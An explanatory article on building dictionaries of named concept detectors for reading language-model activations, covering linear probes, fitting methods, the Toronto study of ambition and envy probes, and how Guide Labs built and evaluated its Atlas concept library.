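# Dictionaries of Named Concept Detectors for Reading AI Models

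## What is a dictionary of named concept detectors?

A named-concept dictionary is a large set of detectors for concepts inside an AI model. Each entry pairs a concept's name, such as "envy" or "orbital mechanics", with a small mathematical function. A researcher runs the model on a text, records the numbers it computes on the way to its output, and passes them to the function, which returns a score for how strongly the concept is present. A dictionary with thousands of entries gives thousands of scores for the same text, and the names of the highest-scoring concepts roughly describe the model's internal state.

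Such dictionaries belong to interpretability research, the study of what happens between a model's input and its output. Their sizes vary widely. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built detectors for four concepts (ambition, investigation, democracy and envy) as a first step toward a broad set for monitoring models. In *Atlas*, Monson, Azim and Adebayo (2025) compiled a library of 33,732 named concepts at Guide Labs, a company that wants to train language models whose internals correspond to the names. *ActivationReasoning* (2025) describes a "concept dictionary" whose entries can be combined into logical rules. For example, an active entry for slurs can trigger the broader concept "hate".

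### Activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new list for every token. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. It is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. Llama-3-8B, a fairly small open model, has 32 layers and lists of 4,096 numbers, so a sentence of twenty tokens produces 640 activations, which contain about 2.6 million numbers in total.

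At the bottom of the stack, the list for "bank" is the same in every sentence. The layers above mix in information from the preceding tokens, so the activation of a passage's last token can carry information about the whole passage. Abdelwahab and colleagues measured accuracies consistent with this. Their detectors did about as well as chance on the initial lists, since a single final token gives little sign of ambition or envy, and far better on every later layer.

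Trying to read an activation by working out what each of its numbers stands for mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron (one position in the activation's list of numbers) in a small language model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

### Concepts as directions

Researchers therefore look for combinations of positions, and a fixed combination is a direction in the space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) connects the popularity of this idea to a 2013 discovery about the vectors that early language models assigned to words. The difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman". Adding roughly the same vector to "king" and to "man" therefore gave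 results near "queen" and "woman". The pattern was less consistent than this famous example suggests. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies on some tests but under 30% on a larger one.

A vector along which a concept's presence seems to vary is a concept direction. According to the linear representation hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, brought into wide use, models represent the properties of their input as such directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write the idea as a sum. If h is the activation for some text, then

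h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

where each z is a number for how much of one concept the text contains, and each a is that concept's vector. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with the Matterhorn, for which an activation would lie far along the directions for "tallness", "symmetry", "pyramid" and "peak", and perhaps along one for "Matterhorn" itself.

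One argument for the hypothesis is that networks compute mostly by multiplying and adding, which Elhage and colleagues argue makes directions the natural format for storing concepts. A neuron in the next layer can detect a concept stored along a direction in one step, while most other formats would take several layers to decode. Experiments also support the hypothesis. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they increased the model's activations along that direction, its output focused more on the bridge. Changing activations along a direction is called steering.

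A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, far fewer than the number of concepts needed to write English competently. The proposed explanation, called superposition, is that a model can use many more directions if they are only nearly at right angles, and that the resulting interference stays small as long as few concepts are active at once. Garg and colleagues proved that if at most k of m concepts are active together, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to store them all and read each one off with a weighted sum. Going from a thousand concepts to a million only doubles that number of dimensions, while doubling the number of concepts active at once quadruples it.

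The hypothesis does not hold for every concept. For example, some models place the days of the week on a circle. Lee and colleagues conclude that one can test the hypothesis only for a particular concept, layer, model and dataset.

### A linear probe, worked through

If a concept lies along a direction, a very simple detector can find it. A probe is a detector that researchers fit to examples labelled as having or lacking the concept. A linear probe computes

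score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w·h multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results. The bias b shifts this sum up or down, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), converts the shifted sum t to a number between 0 and 1.

Take an activation with three numbers, h = (2, −1, 0.5), and a probe with w = (1, 0.5, 2) and b = −1.5. Then

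w·h = (1 × 2) + (0.5 × −1) + (2 × 0.5) = 2.5

w·h + b = 2.5 − 1.5 = 1.0

sigmoid(1.0) ≈ 0.73

Abdelwahab and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.5, so the probe counts the concept as present. A probe on Llama-3-8B has 4,096 weights instead of three, but the arithmetic is otherwise the same. It takes little enough computation to repeat after every word. In one of their stories, an ambition probe's score rises above 0.5 when the newest words imply ambition and falls back once the story moves on.

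During training, an optimiser adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. The model under study does not change. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016), who worked on image classifiers, compared their probes to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once.

Garg and colleagues show that a probe's weights can differ from the direction along which the model represents the concept, using "cat" and "happy" as their example. Suppose that activations have two numbers, and that the model represents "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). A text with 3 units of cat and 2 of happy then has the activation 3(1, 0) + 2(1, 1) = (5, 2). A probe that used the "cat" vector as its weights would return 5, which is too high because it includes the 2 units of happy. The weights (1, −1) return 5 − 2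 = 3, the correct amount of cat, because they are at right angles to the "happy" vector. So the best vector for detecting a concept may be a poor one for steering with it, and a dictionary meant for both uses may need two vectors for each name.

### Two meanings of "dictionary"

The word "dictionary" has two meanings in this field, which has caused some confusion. A named-concept dictionary is a dictionary in the everyday sense, a list of words with something attached to each. In sparse coding, a much older branch of mathematics and signal processing, a dictionary is a set of vectors, not necessarily named, that can be added together a few at a time to rebuild data.

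The sparse-coding sense of "dictionary" reached interpretability mainly through the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns, without labels, to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features out of many. The encoder multiplies the activation by a table of weights, adds a bias and sets every negative result to zero to produce the feature values. The decoder multiplies each value by that feature's vector and adds the results to a fixed offset to approximate the original activation: x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where the f's are the values, the d's are the vectors and b is the offset. Training reduces both the squared error of this reconstruction and the sum of the feature values; reducing the sum keeps most features at zero on any given input. The vectors form the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer language model with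 512 neurons, and obtained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 vectors. Each vector represents a learned feature, which has to be named separately after training.

### Name first or feature first

Researchers can thus build a dictionary in two orders. In the name-first order, a researcher picks a concept, gathers examples with and without it, and fits a detector. In the feature-first order, an SAE or a similar method finds features, and a person or a language model then labels each one based on the inputs that activate it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) calls the first "concept-based interpretability" and the second "reverse engineering".

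Named-concept dictionaries start with the concept's name, and the main argument for this approach is that people can choose which concepts to detect. Someone who wants to monitor a model for envy can build a detector for envy. An SAE doesn't offer that choice and may not find the concept at all. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of refusal. SAEs fitted to activations from general pretraining text generally had no good feature for a model refusing harmful requests, while SAEs fitted to activations from chat-format text did. Named-concept dictionaries can also save work across models. Abdelwahab and colleagues point out that one labelled set of examples per concept can be used for any number of models, whereas each new model needs its own SAE.

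Learned features are also hard to base a reference work on because they may not recur when training is repeated. *From Found to Designed* (Shani, 2026) cites large comparisons in which only a fraction of an SAE's features came back consistently after training from a different random start. Labels added after the features are found can also fit poorly. The method in *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) finds clusters of tokens with similar activations and prompts a language model to label each cluster in two to six words. The prompt doesn't allow the model to label a cluster as just an unknown concept, so a cluster gets a name even if no good one exists.

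But the name-first order has a serious fault, since it can find only what somebody thought to look for. In 2023, researchers trained linear probes on OthelloGPT, a small model that had learned from records of the board game Othello, to see whether its activations held the state of the board. Probes for "black stone" against "white stone" were right only 62–75% of the time. Probes for "my stone" against "your stone", from the point of view of the player about to move, reached 99%. The activations did hold the information, but in terms of "mine" and "yours" rather than the "black" and "white" that a human observer would naturally choose. A low score from a name-first detector is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information, because the model may represent it using different concepts from the ones named.

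### Ontologies and a shared vocabulary

A plain list of names leaves out how the concepts relate. An ontology is a structured set of concepts that includes these relations. For example, it might state that a dog is a kind of mammal and that a mammal is a kind of animal, which together imply that a dog is a kind of animal. *OA-RAG* (2026), which describes a system for giving language models access to ontologies, defines concept B as a direct parent of concept A if the ontology implies that every A is a B and no other concept lies between them. "Mammal" is therefore the direct parent of "dog", and "animal" is a more distant ancestor. Ontologies can also include other relations, such as "part of", which would connect a paw to a dog.

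In a dictionary linked to an ontology, each entry stands for one sense of a word, so "bank" the financial institution and "bank" the side of a river get separate detectors. The ontology also links related entries, so their detectors can be compared. If the "dog" detector gives a high score and the "mammal" detector a low score on the same activation, then either one of the detectors is faulty or the model does not organise animals the way the ontology does.

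People want a shared vocabulary of this sort partly because interpreting each new model from scratch takes a lot of work. Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) propose doing most of that work once, by building a single labelled "Concept Atlas" and aligning every new model with it. A shared vocabulary would also let researchers compare two models, or one model before and after further training, on the same concepts.

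Whoever builds the dictionary has to choose whether its concepts come from people or from the model. Human-made ontologies are easier to read and agree on, but Shani warns that fixing the categories too early may erase distinctions the model would otherwise have learned. Categories drawn from the model avoid that danger but may be very different from any that people recognise. Shani thinks neither source is better in general, and that the choice should depend on what the model is for.

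## How is a detector built for one named concept?

To build a detector for one concept, researchers define the concept, write examples with and without it, check the labels, record the model's activations on each example, fit the detector, and choose which layer and token to read. Abdelwahab and colleagues at the University of Toronto took all six steps for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy.

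### Definitions and matched examples

The Toronto group drafted a definition of each concept, then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, for examples without showing it the draft. Each researcher labelled the examples by hand. This revealed features they relied on but had left out of the definition, so they added them and repeated the process. After two or three rounds, they defined ambition as a character's desire to achieve "a goal, higher status, or result" through effort, skill or courage. This definition is broad enough to cover someone determined to finish a crossword, so a detector fitted to it may respond to more than a reader would expect from the name.

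A probe will use any difference between the positive and negative examples that helps it predict the labels. If the ambitious examples were all dialogue, the probe would partly detect dialogue. To prevent this, the group took 30,000 templates of one to three sentences from old books on Project Gutenberg. For each template, GPT-4o wrote one text with the concept and one without, both copying the template's sentence structure. In one template, Miss Anstice says with decision that she wants the girls to understand something. The positive version is '"I aim to reach a million followers this year," announced Jake confidently.' The negative version is '"I need the followers to see this," posted Sarah with certainty.'

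The instructions for negative examples also ruled out the concept's opposite, so the negatives for ambition are about unrelated subjects rather than laziness. The group deleted any pair that named the concept or a close synonym. For ambition, that included pairs with words containing "ambit" or "aspir".

Some researchers use more closely matched examples. In *PoolBench*, Agarwal (2026) took real passages and used rules to remove or replace only the words that signal a concept such as hedging or negation. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) describes an AI agent that builds a detector on request from 25 pairs of sentences that differ only in the word that carries the concept. This works for gender, where "he" can become "she", but no single word carries ambition, so the two texts in a Toronto pair differ in much of their vocabulary.

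The number of examples per concept varies widely. The Toronto group used thousands, while Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, used 144, which cost less than a cent to generate. For rare behaviour, a researcher may have only a handful of real positive examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested this case on spam and dishonesty. With ten or fewer positives, adding hundreds of extra negatives helped on average. On spam, adding a modest number of positives written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the real ones. Adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, apparently because the probes began to learn the generator's style. This is also a concern for the Toronto datasets, since a single model wrote every example.

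### Checking the labels

GPT-4o does not always write what a prompt asks for, so the group had it re-label every example with a second prompt and compared these labels with human ones. Four people labelled 397 examples for ambition and 500 for envy. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.75 for both concepts, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o matched the human labels on 98% of the ambition examples and 93% of the envy examples. It matched 92% for investigation and democracy, which only one person labelled. The figures for ambition and envy are probably slightly too high, because the group first dropped the examples on which the annotators were most divided or unsure.

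The group then kept only the pairs in which GPT-4o had labelled one text positive and the other negative. The final datasets had 11,854 examples for ambition, 8,296 for investigation, 10,270 for democracy and 15,350 for envy.

### Three ways to fit a detector

Once the labels are settled, the researcher runs each text through the model under study and stores its activations. The simplest way to turn them into a detector is difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation of the negative examples, μ⁻, from that of the positive examples, μ⁺:

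w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

score = w·h

This method assumes that the positive and negative texts differ, on average, only in the concept. If the positive texts mention sport more often than the negative ones, w will point partly towards sport.

The linear probe, whose score is p = sigmoid(w·h + b), is also called a logistic probe. Training it means making the average of this loss as small as possible:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

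Here y is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. The loss is near zero when p is close to y, and grows without limit as p approaches the wrong label. The method assumes that a flat boundary can separate the two groups, and that whatever separates them in the training examples will also separate them in new text.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain why the two methods can disagree. Suppose again that a model represents "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). Texts about cats contain 3 units of cat, and other texts contain none. Both groups range from 0 to 4 units of happy, with an average of 2. The average activations are then (5, 2) and (2, 2), and their difference is (3, 0), which is the "cat" direction. This difference makes a poor detector because a very happy text with no cats, at (4, 4), scores 12, while an unhappy text about cats, at (3, 0),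 scores only 9. A logistic probe would move towards the weights (1, −1), which separate the two groups perfectly by giving every text about cats a score of 3 and every other text a score of 0.

Marks and Tegmark also give a corrected version of difference-in-means:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how the activation's numbers vary together within each group. If the two groups have the same covariance and the data is unlimited, the corrected w points in the same direction as a logistic probe's weights. Marks and Tegmark use the correction only when the new texts come from the same source as the training texts.

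The third method, linear artificial tomography (LAT), needs hardly any labels. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, put each text into a prompt that asks the model to consider the amount of the concept in it, and that breaks off just before the answer. They record the activation at the last token, group the texts into pairs, and scale the difference within each pair to length 1:

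d = (h₁ − h₂) / ‖h₁ − h₂‖

The concept direction v is the first principal component of these differences, meaning the vector of length 1 along which they vary most. The score is v·h. Zou and colleagues found that 5 to 128 pairs were typically enough.

LAT assumes that the concept accounts for more of the variation between paired texts than anything else. It also doesn't determine the sign of v, since v and −v fit equally well, so a researcher needs some labelled examples to find out which of the two points towards more of the concept. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) chooses the sign by majority vote at each layer, and notes that difference-in-means doesn't have this problem.

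Wu and colleagues compared all three methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models from Google. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Difference-in-means averaged 0.942 and the logistic probe 0.940, which is not a significant difference. LAT averaged 0.712, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage because they paired activations at random and did not ask the model about the concept. Abdelwahab and colleagues rejected LAT for continuous monitoring because asking the model requires a separate run for each check.

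### Choosing a layer and a token

Nobody knows in advance which layer will represent a concept best, so researchers usually fit detectors at several layers and compare them. They should compare them on examples that aren't in the final test, because otherwise the chosen layer may have scored best only by chance. Agarwal used the training examples to choose among three layers in each model, then used the same layer for all 17 concepts.

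A passage has one activation per token, so the researcher also needs a rule for combining them or picking one. Researchers often pick the last token's activation because it can contain information from all the earlier tokens. In their study of true and false statements, Marks and Tegmark used the activation at each statement's final punctuation mark. When they used the last word's activation instead, the largest differences sometimes reflected the word itself, and statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

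Other rules average the activations or take the highest score. Agarwal tested 19 rules. Using the last token gave an average AUROC of 0.764, compared with 0.780 for the best rule, which combined windows of tokens. The gap was wider for moderately difficult concepts, between 0.04 and 0.11. The fitting method had a larger effect, with AUROC changing by about 0.15 between difference-in-means and a method based on Zou and colleagues' work.

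The best rule can vary, and *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) picks one for each model and topic by its accuracy on validation examples. Fitting a detector with one rule and using it with another is also risky. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), directions fitted at the last token did worse in every case when the researchers used them to score all tokens and kept the highest score.

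### Results of the Toronto study

Abdelwahab and colleagues fitted logistic probes at every layer of seven open models: Llama-3-8B, two Gemma 2 models and four Qwen2.5 models, the smallest with half a billion parameters. They trained on 70% of the examples, used 10% for validation and tested on the other 20%.

They also fitted much smaller probes, because critics of probing argue that a probe with thousands of weights might learn the concept from the examples instead of finding it in the activations. To do this, they reduced each activation to its position along 20, 40 or 80 directions, the ones along which the activations of the original templates varied most. A probe then needed only one weight per direction. These are the accuracies for Llama-3-8B, reading the last token:

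| Concept | Layer | 20 weights | 40 weights | 80 weights | 4,096 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 1 | 70% | 75% | 82% | 81% |
| Ambition | 15 | 74% | 78% | 80% | 91% |
| Ambition | 32 | 73% | 84% | 88% | 92% |
| Investigation | 1 | 71% | 73% | 78% | 83% |
| Investigation | 15 | 61% | 73% | 79% | 90% |
| Investigation | 32 | 77% | 83% | 87% | 92% |
| Democracy | 1 | 71% | 80% | 88% | 79% |
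| Democracy | 15 | 72% | 74% | 80% | 96% |
| Democracy | 32 | 86% | 89% | 92% | 95% |
| Envy | 1 | 70% | 72% | 76% | 84% |
| Envy | 15 | 74% | 82% | 87% | 95% |
| Envy | 32 | 76% | 81% | 87% | 94% |

With all 4,096 weights, accuracy was about 50% at layer 0, before any transformer layer. It rose to 79–84% after one layer and 90–96% by layer 15, then leveled off. Accuracy was nearly as high for the smallest Qwen model, at 87–95% at layer 15 and at its last layer.

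Even 40 weights gave at least 72% accuracy, which the group takes as evidence that the concept is in the activations and not just in the probe. But with 20 weights, accuracy at layer 15 falls by 17 to 29 points, so much of what the full probe uses must lie outside the 20 directions along which ordinary sentences vary most.

In a second check, the group trained probes on shuffled labels, or on activations from randomised input, and tested them on the real test set. Accuracy fell to around 50% at every layer of every model. This is weak evidence, since a probe trained on random labels cannot predict the real ones, and even a detector that merely counted words would fall to around 50% if trained this way.

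The group also tested whether the probes could follow a concept through a longer text. For each concept, they had GPT-4o write 50 stories, each with three ten-sentence paragraphs without the concept and two linking sentences that contained it. They ran the probe after every word and averaged the scores across the stories. For ambition, at layer 13 of Llama-3-8B, the average rose above 0.5 in the linking sentences and fell below it in the paragraphs. The other concepts and models gave similar results, but at different layers. In Llama-3-8B, layer 31 was best for investigation, layer 7 for democracy and layer 10 for envy. The group chose these layers using the same stories, which may make the results look cleaner than they would on new ones. The averages also don't show how often the probe gives false alarms in individual stories.

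### The 87% problem

The study's most awkward result is that a probe at layer 0 reached 87% for ambition in Llama-3-8B, only five points below the 92% that the last token gave after all 32 layers. The lists at layer 0 do not yet reflect context, so their average over a text depends only on which tokens the text contains, not their order. A probe on these averages should do badly if the model has to infer ambition.

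The templates couldn't prevent this, because they control sentence structure but not vocabulary. The positive examples for ambition mention gruelling training sessions, innovative apps and a milestone of 100,000 followers, while the negative ones mention old photo albums and an evening with a niece and cousin. A probe could classify many of the examples correctly from such words alone. The high scores at later layers might therefore partly reflect the words themselves, which the activations also encode, rather than anything the model inferred from them.

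Abdelwahab and colleagues reply that in the long stories, the rise and fall disappeared when they replaced the last token's activation with a running average of all the activations so far, because two linking sentences hardly change the average of a whole story. They conclude that averaging works only for short texts, and that extracting the concept from longer ones requires the model's own computation.

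The first half of this conclusion is right, but the second doesn't follow. The running averages for Llama-3-8B came from layer 13, so they included much of the model's computation, yet they still failed. The problem seems to be that they covered too much text, not that they lacked context. A fairer comparison would average the layer-0 lists over only the current sentence, and that average might well rise and fall with the story too. The stories do show that the last-token probe follows recent text, as a monitor needs to, but they don't show whether it responds to ambition itself or to words associated with it.

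In other studies, how well a classifier did from words alone depended on the concept. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.914, close to the 0.942 of difference-in-means. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports 0.90–0.98 from words and word pairs for toxicity and for jailbreaking (attempts to get around a model's safeguards), but finds them less adequate for sentiment, where "not bad" is praise. For sycophancy (flattery or undue agreement), *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that a word-based classifier came within 0.01–0.03 of the probe on a Gemma model and within 0.03–0.08 on a Llama model. The gap was larger in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), where sorting questions into six levels of thinking scored 73% from words and 90%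 from activations. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also found word statistics significantly worse than a probe.

A more direct test is to write texts whose wording suggests the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 such requests to test probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for. The probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79% of the time about the property the wording was meant to disguise, compared with about 62% for text-only classifiers. For an ambition detector, an equivalent text would be a story that mentions followers, milestones and start-ups but in which nobody is trying to achieve anything.

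## Where do thousands of concept names come from?

The Toronto group chose four concepts by hand and discussed the definition of each. That would take too long for thousands of concepts, so the builders of large dictionaries collect names in bulk from four main sources: frequent words, dictionary senses, existing labels for SAE features, and concepts mined from a collection of documents.

### Four sources of names

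This choice strongly affects what a dictionary can express. Monson and colleagues illustrate Atlas, the concept library at Guide Labs, with a passage about two Sumerian gods, Enkimdu and Dumuzi, who both want to marry the goddess Inanna. She prefers Enkimdu, a farmer, but her brother argues for Dumuzi, and the two suitors quarrel.

Frequent words are the easiest source. Luo, Ding and colleagues (2024) took the 40,000 most frequent words in the Brown Corpus for *PaCE*. The corpus contains about a million words of American English published in 1961 (*LScDC*, 2019), so a list drawn only from it has no words coined since. For the passage about Inanna, it would have entries such as "god", "farmer" and "marry", but none for two suitors competing for the same bride, an idea that takes several sentences to convey. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make this objection to word lists in general in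 *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs' full account of Atlas.

A word list also has only one entry for a word with several senses. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their example sentences for "kill" could mix harmful meanings with benign ones, such as "killing time". A detector fitted to such a mixture would respond to both harmful and benign uses. The researchers expect the size of the list to compensate, because it also contains less ambiguous words such as "murder" and "spend".

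Dictionary senses solve this problem by giving each meaning of "kill" its own entry. Concept-pedia, which Navigli (2025) presents as a resource for models that handle both images and text, covers more than 165,000 concepts. Each concept is a synset, a group of words that share one meaning, such as "car" and "automobile". A resource like this can also include set phrases, and might well have "love triangle" for the passage about Inanna, but it can only list ideas that already have an established name. Madsen and colleagues wanted concepts as detailed as "gradient clipping for recurrent networks", a technique for stabilising the training of some neural networks. A general dictionary is unlikely to have an entry for that.

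Concept names can also come from the labels given to SAE features. Wu and colleagues took the concepts for AxBench from such labels. Each label began as a description of something inside a model, and the labels can include patterns that no lexicographer would list. However, starting from features also means that some concepts are missing and that labels may fit poorly.

The last source is a corpus, a large collection of documents. A person or a language model describes pieces of the text in short phrases, and the builder then groups phrases with similar meanings. The phrases can describe a whole paragraph, its purpose or its tone, so this source is the most flexible of the four. But the grouping can lose the point of a passage. Atlas's tags for the story of Inanna included "goddess-suitors" and "character-conflicts", which describe it well. In the finished library, "goddess-suitors" became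 part of "Divine Feminine Figures" and "character-conflicts" became part of "Interpersonal disputes", neither of which mentions courtship.

### How Guide Labs built Atlas

Guide Labs built Atlas to supply concept labels for training its language model Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues wanted concepts at every level of detail, from "machine learning" down to single techniques. They also wanted the labels to be understandable to people, apply to short stretches of text, and cover style as well as subject.

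They began with 6.6 million documents: web pages, academic writing and encyclopedias, mathematics, computer code, and questions with answers. A long document may cover several unrelated subjects, so they split each document into chunks. A program added whole sentences to a chunk until it reached 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code because a single idea often takes more space there. This produced 44 million chunks.

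Mistral-Small-3.1, an open language model with 24 billion parameters, then tagged every chunk by filling in four to six fields, which varied with the type of text. The fields for web pages covered topic, purpose, tone and minor subjects, while those for mathematics also covered proof technique and difficulty. For a chunk about finding rare Pokémon in a video game, the tags included "shiny-mechanics", "how-to", "neutral" and "random-generation". The team chose this model mainly because it followed the required format. If 1% of its answers had been malformed, they would have lost almost half a million chunks.

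The model produced about 500 million tags, of which 14 million were distinct. Only about a million of those appeared more than 15 times. Madsen and colleagues accepted the redundancy because they could merge duplicates later but could not recover a concept the model had missed.

Turning 14 million tags into a usable vocabulary took four steps.

**Clustering.** The team removed hyphens and other formatting differences from the tags, then used an embedding model to turn each tag into a vector of 768 numbers. Phrases with similar meanings get similar vectors, so "missing pet" is close to "missing dog". The team grouped the vectors with k-means, an algorithm that starts with k centres, assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until little changes. The researcher has to choose k. Too small a value puts unrelated ideas in the same cluster,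 and too large a value splits one idea into several. The team tried nine values from 100 to 100,000 and had the Mistral model rate samples of ten tags for coherence. The ratings levelled off between 40,000 and 80,000 clusters, and the team chose 80,000, or about 175 tags per cluster.

The Mistral model filtered the clusters by rating tags from each cluster's centre, tags from its edge and tags picked at random, on a scale of 1 to 10. To pass, a cluster had to score at least 9 at the centre, 8 for the random tags and 7 at the edge. Monson and colleagues report that 17,443 clusters failed and 62,557 passed. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* illustrates the kind of cluster that failed with "karrablast", "karol", "kadare" and "kalendar", which have similar spellings but nothing else in common.

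The Mistral model read a sample of 50 to 100 tags from each remaining cluster, with common tags more likely to be sampled. It then wrote a name of one to six words and a one-sentence description for the cluster.

Many of the named concepts were near-duplicates, so the team merged them. They turned each name and description into a vector and linked each concept to any of its 20 nearest neighbours with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and 1 means exactly the same direction. An algorithm then grouped closely linked concepts, and a language model wrote a new name and description for each group. For example, "Machine Learning Foundations" and "Applied Machine Learning" became "Machine Learning Methods & Applications". The first pass left about 39,000 concepts. Further passes, with the threshold lowered to 0.90 and then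 0.85, left somewhat over 33,000.

The final count is 33,732 labels. Madsen and colleagues list about 33,606 mined concepts for content. The company wrote the other labels itself, with roughly 80 for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 for matters relevant to alignment. Madsen and colleagues sometimes give the full total as the number of mined concepts.

### The annotator

Tagging and clustering had covered only a sample, and the company wanted labels for its whole training corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens. It therefore trained an annotator, a model that reads a chunk of text and predicts which of the 33,732 labels apply. The annotator uses only the text, not the internals of the model being interpreted. It supplies labelled examples, much as GPT-4o did for the Toronto group.

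A small embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, turns the chunk into a vector. For each content concept, the annotator scores this vector with a learned list of weights, as a linear probe does. Separate linear classifiers predict the tone, demographic and alignment labels. Madsen and colleagues trained the annotator on about 2.3 million chunks, selected so that rare concepts would have enough examples.

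The training data contained no reliable negatives, because the tagger could have missed a concept that was present in a chunk. The team therefore trained on the positive labels and added a term that discouraged overconfident predictions for unlabelled concepts. Anyone who fits probes to Atlas's labels has the same problem, because a chunk without the label "envy" may still be about envy.

Missing labels also make ordinary accuracy figures misleading, since a correct prediction counts as an error if the tagger missed the concept. Madsen and colleagues instead asked a language model to rate how strongly each label was present in its chunk, from 1 to 5, and counted a rating of 2 or more as a success. The original tags averaged 3.62, the merged concepts 3.50, and the annotator's predictions on new chunks 2.94. The success rate was 97.5% for the tags and 98.0% for the merged concepts.

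That is a low bar, because the judge's instructions define 2 as "weakly present/tangentially related", which includes surface-level mentions. The judge was also the same Mistral model that had written the tags, rated the clusters and named them, so it might repeat its earlier mistakes. People who rated labels on samples of 50 chunks gave scores about 0.4 points higher than the judge's, which suggests that the judge did not score the labels too high. But the annotator's average of 2.94 is just below the level for "moderately present", so many of its labels probably describe something marginal in the text.

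### Do people recognise the concepts?

A language model can write a plausible name for almost any group of phrases, and another model may then approve it. Madsen and colleagues therefore used human annotators to test whether the groups made sense to people and whether Atlas's names fit the groups.

The annotators worked from lists of words that were unusually common in the chunks with a given concept. The measure is called lift:

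lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

Here P(w | c) is how often word w appears in chunks labelled with concept c, and P(w) is how often it appears overall. If "orbit" made up 0.5% of the words in one concept's chunks and 0.01% of all words, its lift would be 50.

The study used 100 concepts. The team had already sorted the finished library into the Library of Congress's subject classes for books, and they took ten concepts from each of the nine largest classes and ten from the rest. In the first phase, nine people saw the word lists without Atlas's names. They named each list and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly its words formed a single concept. Of the 303 responses, 55% had a rating of 4 or 5, 27% had a 3, and 17% had a 1 or 2, which meant the words were incoherent or noisy.

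This result is worse than the earlier filter would suggest, since all the mined concepts came from clusters that the Mistral model had rated as highly coherent. This may be partly because a word list is poorer evidence than the tags themselves. The annotators also disagreed a good deal. The intraclass correlation was 0.43, so differences between the concepts accounted for a little under half of the variation in ratings.

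In the second phase, eight people rated how well several possible names fitted each word list, without knowing where the names came from. The options were Atlas's name, two names that other annotators had written in the first phase, and two near misses. One near miss was the name of a different concept whose name had a similar vector, and the other came from a nearby place in the Library of Congress classes. A few sets used a deliberately generic name in place of a missing human one. The raters covered 34 concepts and gave 1,025 ratings:

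| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 | 205 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 | 402 |
| Near miss with a similar name | 2.72 | 205 |
| Near miss from a nearby class | 2.08 | 205 |
| Generic filler | 1.62 | 8 |

Raters gave Atlas's names a 4 or 5 in 79% of cases, compared with 63% for the human names. Atlas's lead was also larger for coherent word lists (about half a point) than for incoherent ones (0.22 points). If the language model had only been good at inventing plausible names, the lead should have been about as large for incoherent lists.

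The study is big enough to support its main comparison. The human names had an advantage, since their writers worked from the same word lists that the raters used. But the writers may not have known some of the technical fields well, and an expert might have written better names. So the study shows that Atlas's names are, on average, at least as good as those a non-specialist writes from a word list.

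The study is much weaker evidence about the library as a whole. The 34 concepts are about 0.1% of the total, and 20 of them received most of the ratings. Even if a random sample of 34 had contained no bad names, up to about 8% of the names in Atlas, or some 2,800, could still plausibly be bad. The 17% figure can't be applied to the library either, because it is a share of responses rather than of concepts, and because science makes up 38% of the library but only a tenth of the concepts in the first phase. Anyone relying on a particular entry would need to check it. The study also tested only whether names fitted lists of words, and a name can pass that test even if a detector built for it works badly.

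### Who decides what gets in?

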